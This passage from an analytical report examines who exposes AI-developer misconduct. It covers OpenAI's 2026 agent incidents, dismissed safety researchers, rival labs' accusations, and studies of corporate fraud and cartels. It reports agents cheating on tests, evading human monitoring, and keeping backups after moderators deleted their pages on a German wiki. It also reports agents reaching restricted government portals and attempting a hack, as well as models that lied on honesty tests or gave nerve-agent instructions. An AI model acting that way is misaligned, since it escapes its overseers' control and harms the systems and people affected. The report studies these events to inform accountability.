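### The German wiki

While METR was finishing its report, the researchers Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, were looking for other traces of rogue agents. They asked an AI model what kinds of website such agents might use and then checked its suggestions, according to Willison. In late August they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers. The agents had been exchanging tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitoring.

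Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on September 4 in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reporting that the activity began in May. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet, which the researchers could not have known for certain. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted a wider inquiry and met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. The company has reason to deny this, but staff who lose an argument with its lawyers may well remember ordinary legal caution as obstruction. Emails from August could probably show whether the lawyers discouraged the investigation.

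Nolan also overstates the Reuters article, describing it as saying that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet. The Reuters text of September 4 reports only that officials kept the matter secret and that unnamed people resisted a wider investigation.

OpenAI confirmed the incident after the report came out. It argued that the episode resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents. This defense has some merit, since OpenAI's August 26 post did describe agents leaving notes for each other in outside systems. But the post used a "hypothetical example". If OpenAI already knew about the wiki, as the Reuters sources said, it had a real example and chose not to use it. The post was accurate, but it did not tell readers that a particular website had been affected.

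The wiki's moderators were the first people outside OpenAI to notice something odd. They began deleting pages in June, and one agent responded by telling the others where to find a backup. Moderators of a small website could hardly be expected to guess that an AI developer was behind the activity.

Microsoft may have had a better chance of noticing. According to the researchers, server logs suggested that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. There is no public sign that Microsoft noticed or told anyone, which is consistent with how little hosts usually see of their customers' work. Even if Microsoft had known, its silence would be hard to interpret because it has a stake in OpenAI.

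Officials may have heard about the wiki before the public did. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report about it from OpenAI, but would not give the date. US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the July attack whether it knew of similar cases, and according to Ryan it refused to answer. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office complained that OpenAI's reply acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote without describing or counting them. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover these events. If he is right, OpenAI could decline to answer the representatives, even though the Commission had the power to require answers.

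### Medicare and US government websites

In June an OpenAI model that was researching Australian health costs reached parts of a Medicare statistics portal that were not meant to be public. Three other government systems may also have been affected. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), and the government disclosed the incident on September 24. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the incident in a speech to the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the delay.

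OpenAI says that its model accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese called the incident a hack and said that the model had also written files to an internal server, a claim that investigators were still examining. Both say there is no evidence that the model reached patients' records. Neither disputes the 84 days, although Albanese had a political interest in sounding tough and OpenAI had an interest in playing the incident down.

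OpenAI may not be to blame for the whole delay. Since the incident happened in June, the government must have known about it for at least two days, and possibly as long as a month, before telling the public. Emails and text messages that had come to light by early December showed "delays and worries in Canberra", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

On September 25, the day after the Australian announcement, OpenAI disclosed that an internal review had found its agents interacting with US government websites in "unexpected ways". *OpenAI Says Its Agents Interacted in 'Unexpected Ways' With Government Sites* (Ruskin, 2026) reports that the sites included two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission and one with Census Bureau data. The most serious incident was an attempt to hack an Education website, reported in *OpenAI agents accessed Census,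 SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that the agents acted without the company's knowledge, and quotes Altman's admission that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing such incidents.

This is the only later incident that OpenAI announced first. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but the timing suggests that two embarrassing reports in three weeks had made silence look riskier.

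| Incident | When it happened | First public source | Lag to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | From May | OpenAI, in August | About 3 months |
| Hugging Face break-in | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, the affected company | 5 days (10 for OpenAI's part in it) |
| Modal customer's account | From July 9 | Hugging Face, without a name; then Modal | 18 days (19 for the name) |
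| German wiki | From May | Outside researchers, with unnamed insiders adding what OpenAI knew | 3 to 4 months |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | Australian government, after OpenAI told it | About 3 to 4 months |
| US government websites | Before OpenAI's review | OpenAI | Unclear, though Altman conceded that OpenAI had been slow |

No investor or commercial partner with inside knowledge was the first source for any of these incidents. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but Hugging Face learned of the attack because it was the target. The two shortest delays before public disclosure followed attacks on companies that had customers of their own to warn. The public waited months to learn of incidents in which the affected party was a dormant wiki or could not tell what had happened.

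Staff were most useful after someone else had found the first evidence. Outsiders could prove that agents had used the wiki, but only insiders could say that OpenAI already knew, which turned a technical curiosity into a question about the company's honesty. But the story might never have come out if two researchers had not investigated.

### The three dismissals

On October 1, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A spokesperson said an investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused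 of sharing confidential company information* (2026).

About a week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond "the mandates of our jobs". They feared that the dismissals, and OpenAI's statements about them, would discourage colleagues from speaking freely about safety. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in, and to preserve people's ability to follow what advanced models are doing.

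Their individual accounts are quite different from one another:

- Korbak had been a point of contact for METR. He says OpenAI told him that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. Talking to METR, he says, was his job.
- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' written reasoning understandable to people. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI allegedly told him that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations.
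- Wang says that she opened an executive's email by accident, because an IT error had left it accessible to her, and reported this within minutes.

OpenAI replied on October 9 with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It said that the three had broken clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had mishandled.

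### The White House accord

The firings came at an awkward time for OpenAI. On September 12, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In late September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, in which AI companies made four commitments, including one to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that it was not legally enforceable. According to Koch, OpenAI fired the three researchers two days after Brockman signed.

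Koch and his co-authors see this as a broken promise. They help whistleblowers for a living and want stronger laws, so they have a reason to read it that way. A company can welcome evaluators and still insist on deciding which documents they get. Still, the accord's value depends a lot on people in Korbak's position, because an evaluator with a few days on site has to rely on an employee to explain which records exist and which ones matter. An employee who can be fired for being too helpful, and who does not know where the limit is, will probably be less helpful. METR had already acknowledged that wanting to keep companies willing to cooperate affected some of its judgement calls, so evaluators and employees now both have a reason to hold back.

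### Confidentiality or retaliation

On one reading, OpenAI enforced an ordinary rule. Its research systems had just proved vulnerable, and details of how agents had got out could help an attacker. Its agreement with METR let OpenAI decide what to publish, down to the number of extracts from the models' reasoning. An employee who shared the same material informally would have undermined that agreement, even with good intentions. OpenAI may also be unable to explain the firings without revealing the information it wants to protect or exposing itself to a lawsuit.

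On the other reading, OpenAI punished people who had made it easier for outsiders to criticise the company. All three worked on safety, and they lost their jobs within a month of the wiki story and within days of the disclosures about Medicare and the US government. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, and Balesni says it objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organisations. If Wang's account is complete, dismissal was far too harsh a response to a mistake she reported herself.

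Some of the evidence people cite is weaker than it looks. Under either explanation of the firings, OpenAI would likely refuse to give details, and the researchers would likely insist that they acted properly, since they need to find new jobs. The timing is suspicious, but so much went wrong at OpenAI in September that almost any dismissal that autumn would have come soon after some embarrassment. Both explanations can also be true, if the three researchers broke a rule that OpenAI seldom enforces against anyone else.

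If the Journal's report is right, both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni were dismissed over information that went to outside safety organisations, but disagree about whether OpenAI had authorised sharing it. Even on the interpretation more favourable to OpenAI, the company fired people for telling safety evaluators too much and did not publicly explain how much would have been acceptable. The effect on colleagues who have to answer an evaluator's questions is likely to be similar under either interpretation.

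Several pieces of evidence could decide between them:

- **The messages.** METR presumably still has whatever Korbak sent it. Comparing that with the terms of METR's engagement would show whether he went beyond them.
- **The email logs.** OpenAI's systems should record when Wang opened the executive's email and when she reported it. If the gap was a few minutes, her account is probably right on the central point. If she opened several emails over several days, it is not.
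- **The start of the investigation.** An inquiry that began with a security alert would favour OpenAI. One that began after the researchers had objected to a decision would favour them.
- **Similar cases.** Sales staff and engineers also share confidential material with outsiders. If OpenAI usually responds to such lapses with a warning, it has to explain why it dismissed these three.

By early December, neither side appeared to have released any of this. On the public evidence, the first reading is possible but the second is somewhat easier to believe, mainly because of Wang's case. That judgement rests on her own untested account, and OpenAI disputes the researchers' version of events, so a single log file could change it. Such evidence may come out even if neither side volunteers it. Ryan promised hearings on OpenAI's incidents if the Democrats won the House of Representatives in November,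 and they did. A House committee can demand records from both OpenAI and METR.

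## Rival developers' accusations against each other

OpenAI can dismiss its own safety researchers but not Anthropic's, some of whom used to work at OpenAI. People at a rival can therefore criticise a developer fairly safely, and their employer may win customers if they do. If this theory is right, they will raise too many alarms.

### Grok 4's missing safety report

Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model on July 9, 2025, without a *model card* (or system card), the report in which developers usually describe a new model's safety tests. Researchers at two competitors objected publicly. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible”* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called it "reckless". Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to post because he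 worked for a competitor.

Their main claim was easy to check, because anyone could see that xAI had published no report. Willison had already pointed this out on July 10, so the public did not need a rival to discover it. The researchers could explain why the missing report mattered, and their employers' names helped to make it news. The critics were asking xAI to meet a standard it had already accepted. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, xAI had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its models' abilities and risk assessments.

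Marks had less evidence for his claim that other developers at least do something to assess safety before release and document it, but that "xAI does not". He could see that xAI had documented nothing, but not whether it had run any tests. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it was false to say the company had not tested for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results.

xAI published a model card dated August 20, six weeks after the release. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company named the model's expert-level biology as its "area of highest concern". With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored up to 71% on a test of virology problems on which human experts score about 22%. The information that xAI had held back was therefore exactly what overseers would have wanted in July. xAI also had good news to report, since the model with its new safeguards answered at most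 1% of the harmful requests in the company's main test set. But those results describe the version on sale in August, so they do not show what xAI had tested before the launch.

Outsiders could now check xAI's claims. The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that Grok 4 still gave instructions for making the nerve agent sarin after xAI had said its safeguards were in place, though the model later began refusing. The post also points out that xAI first credited the UK's AI Security Institute with testing the model's hacking abilities, then removed the institute's name without announcing the change. xAI also promised not to release models that lied in half or more of the cases in a standard honesty test, and a week later it released a coding model that lied in 71.9% of them. Outsiders could catch this breach only because xAI had published both the rule and the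 score.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the rivals' criticism. xAI was already late with a safety framework it had promised in February, and European rules on general-purpose models began to apply on August 2. The company has continued to publish model cards, including xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which is about 40 pages long. By then California's SB 53 also gave it a legal reason to publish. In a framework last updated two days before that law took effect, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with it. The criticism may have sped up the first card, but the law probably had more to do with the later ones.

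xAI published more but did not become a leader in safety. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, it fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Microsoft also criticised Grok 4, which it sells through its Azure cloud. On its product page, *Grok 4*, Microsoft tells customers that in its own tests the model was "less aligned" than others it sells directly and more likely to produce harmful content. Companies seldom criticise products they sell, so this deserves some weight. But Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models and owns part of OpenAI, so it loses little if the warning leads a customer to pick one of those instead.

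### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024, Meta asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop its competitor OpenAI from restructuring. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit business. It planned to turn the business into a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Under the plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could oppose the plan because they supervise charities.

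Reuters' *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit* (2024) reports Meta's warning that start-ups would enjoy the advantages of nonprofit status until they were about to make money. Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI's for-profit conversion too* quotes Meta's prediction of more ventures that are "notionally charitable until they are potentially profitable". These arguments concern tax and fair competition, and officials could assess them without secret information about OpenAI. Meta develops its own AI models, so it would have gained if OpenAI found it harder to raise money. CalMatters (2025) noted that Musk was also trying to block OpenAI's conversion in court.

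Other critics had less to gain commercially. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reports that a group of nonprofits petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Later that month Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by legal experts, nonprofits and ten former OpenAI employees, wrote to both attorneys general. Its letter listed six safeguards at risk, including the rule that profit comes second to OpenAI's charitable mission and a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did.

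On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. In a follow-up letter that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that this "control" might mean very little, because directors of the new company would still have to balance the mission against profit, whoever appointed them. The campaign asked for the company's certificate of incorporation to include a duty to put the mission first. It also asked for a way to enforce that duty, such as a nonprofit board that could fire the company's directors and executives.

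The attorneys general reached agreements with OpenAI in late October 2025. The table compares the main safety terms with earlier requests.

| Safety term | Earlier request | Link between them |
|---|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission; this goes in its certificate | The May letter asked for a mission-first duty in the certificate, covering all decisions | The closest match, though narrower |
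| The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors | The May letter asked for the power to fire them | Weak: OpenAI confirmed this power to Bonta within days, so it had probably planned it already |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release | The campaign asked for stronger nonprofit control generally | Very weak: the committee already had this power |
| The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board | The April letter asked for a more independent board | Loose |
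| The company adopts OpenAI's charter, including the promise to stop competing | The April letter asked OpenAI to keep that promise | Plausible, though the promise is not in the certificate |

None of the terms can be confidently traced to an outside submission, and none resembles anything in the published extracts from Meta's letter. Meta wanted Bonta to block the conversion, and he did not. Both reviews also seem to have begun before Meta wrote. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says Delaware's review began on October 9, 2024, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had spent a year and a half on the matter. The Delaware announcement credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for OpenAI's change of plan and mentions no outside group. Elected officials have a reason to keep the credit for themselves,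 so this omission is only weak evidence that the letters had no effect.

It is easy to overrate such a deal. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the parties agreed that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt a release, so this power was apparently not new. Delaware nevertheless announced it as one of the commitments that Attorney General Kathy Jennings had secured. The agreements still made it harder for OpenAI to take the power away quietly, because OpenAI must now give California advance notice of any material change to it.

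California also recorded that it was relying "expressly and solely" on information and assurances from OpenAI. This is partly a legal precaution that lets the state reopen the matter if OpenAI misled it, but it is also consistent with what the critics supplied. Even the former OpenAI employees relied largely on public statements, court filings and press reports in their April letter. They helped officials mainly by asking good questions and proposing legal wording.

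According to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*, the judge refused to let twelve former OpenAI employees file a brief in Musk's lawsuit because it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions.

When a rival with an obvious motive joins a dispute, it can also become easier to dismiss critics who have no such motive. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* describes a 13-page letter of May 15, 2025, in which OpenAI's lawyers mentioned Musk nearly 20 times and told Bonta that his critics' legal arguments "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". A leader of the nonprofit coalition complained that OpenAI was implying they worked with Musk. Not For Private Gain responded that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from one. Some of the arguments did overlap, as OpenAI said, but that did not make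 them wrong.

Critics still disagree about how much the final terms are worth. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no sign that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan, although a campaign has some reason to see its own efforts as successful. The statement also pointed out that nearly the same people sat on both boards, and that a non-public document from 2024 sets out the safety committee's powers.

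### Accusations of copying

US developers accuse Chinese companies of *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable R1 model had just alarmed American investors. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

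Anthropic gave precise numbers, but the proof is in its account records, which only investigators with access could check. It said it had traced the accounts partly through internet addresses and payment or usage patterns. DeepSeek's researchers told the scientists who reviewed their R1 paper for *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. They conceded that its underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text generated by other AI models. This makes the accusation harder to test, because a model may repeat a competitor's phrases even if its developer did not deliberately copy anything.

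The accusers had much to gain. Copying would help explain how a company with fewer chips had caught up, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Copying also happens outside China, as Musk's admission about xAI at his trial showed.

Most of this is commercial information. Anthropic connected it to safety by arguing that a copied model may keep dangerous abilities but lose the safeguards. Outsiders can test a publicly available Chinese model for missing safeguards. Barak, for instance, wrote that people could easily jailbreak DeepSeek's R1. Such a test would help an overseer whether or not the copying accusation is true, but it cannot show where the model's abilities came from.

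### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI now attack each other's honesty. During the Super Bowl in February 2026, Anthropic ran advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. They showed an AI adviser interrupting personal advice to promote a product. Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest", and it did show something OpenAI had promised not to do.

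The dispute became more serious later that month, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, whose terms Anthropic had refused. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Dario Amodei described OpenAI's account of the deal as "mendacious" and "safety theater", and some of Altman's comments as "straight up lies" (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*).

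Amodei had lost a customer to OpenAI and wanted his staff to feel that refusing had been right. But he was writing to colleagues, so the memo is probably better evidence of what he believed than a press release would be, though it is poor evidence of whether Altman lied. The full contract could show whether its protections against surveillance and autonomous weapons were real, but the public had only the extracts that OpenAI chose to release.

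Within days OpenAI revised the agreement to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans more clearly, and Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement. This gave some support to Amodei's complaint about the contract, though not to the tone of his memo, for which he apologised. Many people outside Anthropic had also criticised the deal, so there is no reason to think the leaked memo caused the change.

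Each company was also open to the criticism it made of the other. Goldman notes that Anthropic had just dropped its promise to hold back a model unilaterally if it did not know how to make it safe, and that OpenAI had removed explicit bans on military use in 2024. In the July 2026 index, Anthropic received a C+ and OpenAI a C. These grades rest on the institute's own judgement, but the gap between them is much smaller than the one the two chief executives suggest.

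### Safety warnings as a bid for regulation

Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say that the companies' warnings about AI are themselves a commercial strategy. David Sacks accused the industry's pessimists of "regulatory capture", meaning that they want rules written to suit established companies. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance similarly suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. In September 2026, the chief executives of both companies called for regulation and independent testing before release. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, experts and former government evaluators thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

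Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The pause is better evidence of sincerity than a speech because it delays a product, but outsiders must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of how long and how complete it was.

The evidence does not fit a simple story of regulatory capture. A company that wanted the government to burden its smaller competitors should welcome compulsory audits, but OpenAI has lobbied against them in several states. Its lobbying fits better with a company that wants to look responsible while avoiding rules it does not control. Anthropic's warnings may also have hurt Anthropic. Official worry about Mythos contributed to the Fable 5 order, so a warning meant purely as marketing would have backfired badly.

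The administration itself later took the danger more seriously. By May 2026 it was considering government reviews of powerful models before release, and the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but he relies on New York Times reporting for the possible reviews. Officials could test Mythos directly, so they did not have to judge Anthropic's motives on this point.

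Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction draws attention away from existing dangers, such as the use of AI in weapons. If she is right, the companies could be sincere about every danger they mention and still mislead people about which dangers need attention first.

### Testing each other by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more cooperative approach in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on August 27. The models were already on sale, although Goldman describes such tests as taking place before release.

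Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which too readily helped with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. It found some tendency to flatter users in every model tested except o3. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on some jailbreak tests. On questions designed to make a model invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70%, while OpenAI's models refused less often but made more things up.

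Agreement made several things possible that an accusation does not:

- **Better access.** The companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards on their models so that these would not interfere with the tests. An ordinary customer cannot ask for that. A developer can also cut a rival off, as Anthropic did that August when it withdrew OpenAI's normal access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms. It said that access for safety testing would continue.
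- **Good results as well as bad.** Anthropic told the public that o3 compared well with its own best models, which a rival acting alone would have had little reason to do.
- **Problems on both sides.** Flattery affected almost every model, so neither company could use it against the other. A company looking for ammunition would probably have left it out.

The exercise was also limited because each company chose its own tests and knew its own models better, which made the comparisons uneven. The tests covered public models, so they could not show whether either company had skipped a safety review or what it was using internally. Both had an interest in looking responsible, and either could refuse to take part again. A rival that depends on a competitor's permission may soften its findings to keep that permission, much as METR admitted doing with OpenAI.

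### False, exaggerated, selective or just self-serving

A regulator should respond differently to each kind of strategic claim, and the evidence supports some of these labels better than others.

- **True but self-serving.** xAI really had released Grok 4 without a safety report, and its competitors stood to gain by mentioning it. The right response was to ask xAI for the report.
- **Exaggerated.** Anthropic's advertisements started from a real plan to put advertising in ChatGPT and showed a much worse version of it. Marks's remark about xAI's testing may belong here too, but xAI has never said exactly which tests it ran before the release.
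- **Selective.** OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta, accurately, that some critics made the same arguments as its competitors. They gave much less attention to the critics who had no commercial stake. A regulator can correct for this by hearing from those critics directly.
- **False.** Nobody has shown that any of the rivals' accusations described here was an outright falsehood. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the most serious ones are also the hardest to disprove. To show that Amodei was wrong to call Altman a liar, someone would need the full contract and good evidence of what Altman believed when he described it.

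## Evidence from corporate fraud, cartels and whistleblower programmes

The AI cases are too few to show how often each kind of insider speaks up, and they include only those in which information became public. In larger samples of corporate fraud, price-fixing and whistleblowing, employees exposed far more wrongdoing than competitors or business partners did. Competitors sometimes report each other, but usually when they are breaking the law together and the first to confess escapes punishment.

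### Who exposed fraud in large US companies

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) looked for the first person or organisation to expose each of 216 alleged frauds at US companies with at least $750 million in assets. The researchers started from 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. Lawyers sue almost automatically when bad news lowers a share price, so a serious fraud was unlikely to be missing from the list. Removing weak suits was harder. The researchers kept the 501 suits against large domestic companies, then dropped those that judges had dismissed, those that settled for under $3 million, and some that did not concern fraud by management. Companies almost always settle such suits without admitting wrongdoing, so a few of the 216 may have been gross negligence or mistakes.

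For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to identify who started the events that exposed the fraud, which was not always the person the press had credited. Reporters called Sherron Watkins the Enron whistleblower, for example, but the researchers credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal. Share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the dates the researchers chose, which suggests they usually chose correctly.

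Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds themselves. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
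| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The figure for short sellers is partly a guess. They seldom identify themselves, so the researchers also credited them with exposing frauds that came to light after an unusual rise in bets against the company. The figure for employees may be too low, because some of the newspaper stories could have begun with an employee's secret tip.

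Banks do not appear in the table, although they lend to companies and see much of their finances. Dyck and colleagues cite the legal scholar John Coffee's explanation that banks had neither a duty nor a right to disclose mere doubts about a client. An AI developer's cloud provider is in a similar position. The absence of banks and the low figure for shareholders fit the prediction that partners and investors will report too little.

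The table's implications for competitors are less clear. It counts clients and competitors together, so competitors alone exposed at most seven of the 152 frauds, and mostly smaller ones. They may rarely have known about the fraud, or they may have known and kept quiet. The sample can't show whether competitors make many false accusations, because the researchers deliberately excluded suits that came to nothing.

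Sources who mostly had inside information were about 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud than those who did not. Employees often come across wrongdoing at work, whereas a short seller has to search through accounts to find it. This advantage was no longer statistically clear once the researchers weighted the cases by size, probably because outsiders have more reason to investigate a very large fraud. Outsiders might likewise put more effort into investigating the largest AI developers, though they have nothing like published accounts to examine when a model is internal.

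Sources with an obvious motive to criticise a company were sometimes right. When Fortune magazine was preparing its first critical article about Enron, the company's chairman, Kenneth Lay, complained to the managing editor that the reporter was relying on someone who would profit if Enron's share price fell. Lay may have been right about the source, but Enron was committing fraud.

### Rewards and retaliation

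Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. The reward matters most in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as health care. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those elsewhere.

The gap is large, but it is based on only seven employees in 17 health care cases. The researchers tested two other explanations, that people in regulated industries are more sensitive to wrongdoing and that health care companies have fewer layers of management. Neither explained the difference. Three whistleblowers whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after waiting years.

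Rewards might also encourage false claims. The researchers found no sign of this, since a smaller share of shareholder suits were dismissed or settled for small sums in health care (13 of 30) than in other industries (272 of 471). This evidence is indirect, because lawyers acting for shareholders bring those suits, and an employee's false tip to the government might never lead to one.

Employees who could not expect a reward usually did badly. In 14 of the 17 cases where the employee's name became public, the employee lost their job, left under pressure or had to accept very different duties. Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to make money from what he knew. He bet against the company's shares until he realised that this broke insider-trading rules, then offered his information to a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government. He got one small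 consulting contract and could not find another job.

These figures probably understate how much people suffer for speaking up, because those who expected the worst consequences stayed silent. Auditors who exposed a fraud also suffered. Half of them lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where someone else exposed the fraud.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees more protection against dismissal and changed the rules for auditors. Afterwards, the share of exposed frauds that auditors brought to light rose from 6% to 24%, while the share brought to light by employees fell from 18% to 13%. The later period covers only 38 cases, so the fall may be chance, but there is no sign that the new protection helped. Even when a law stops an employer from firing a whistleblower, colleagues may be hostile and other companies may refuse to hire them.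 In AI, where a few developers employ most of the specialists, difficulty finding another job may be the more serious problem.

### Cartel leniency and the race to confess

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Each member has evidence of the offence but cannot expose the others without exposing itself. Leniency programmes give members a reason to confess by waiving the fine for the first one that does. The United States strengthened its programme in 1993, and the European Union introduced one in 1996.

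Suppose two companies each expect to earn another $30 million from their cartel, and each would face a $100 million fine if officials proved the case. Officials have a 20% chance of discovering the cartel on their own. If both companies stay silent, each expects $30 million in profit minus $20 million in expected fines, or $10 million. A company that confesses first gives up the profit but pays no fine, so it ends up with nothing, while the other company pays $100 million.

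Staying silent is therefore the better choice only if the companies trust each other. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first and can expect to lose $50 million, which is better than losing $100 million by staying silent while the other confesses. In this example, a company should confess if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that its partner will. If the chance of discovery rises to 50%, a company that stays silent can expect to lose $20 million even if its partner also stays silent, so both should confess.

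Without a fine, companies have no reason to race to confess. A company that confesses gives up its profit and gains nothing in return, and it has no reason to fear that its partner will confess first. Leniency therefore requires an offence, a substantial penalty, and officials who might find the evidence on their own.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested whether the US leniency programme worked. His data covered 207 cartels that officials discovered between 1985 and 2005, according to *Cartel destabilization effect of leniency programs* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2022). He estimated how the number of discoveries changed after the programme was introduced, allowing for economic growth, fines and the Justice Department's budget. Discoveries rose to a peak and then fell. Miller concluded that this pattern was consistent with leniency both exposing existing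 cartels and discouraging new ones. However, nobody knows how many cartels remain hidden, and the fall could also mean that officials had become worse at finding them.

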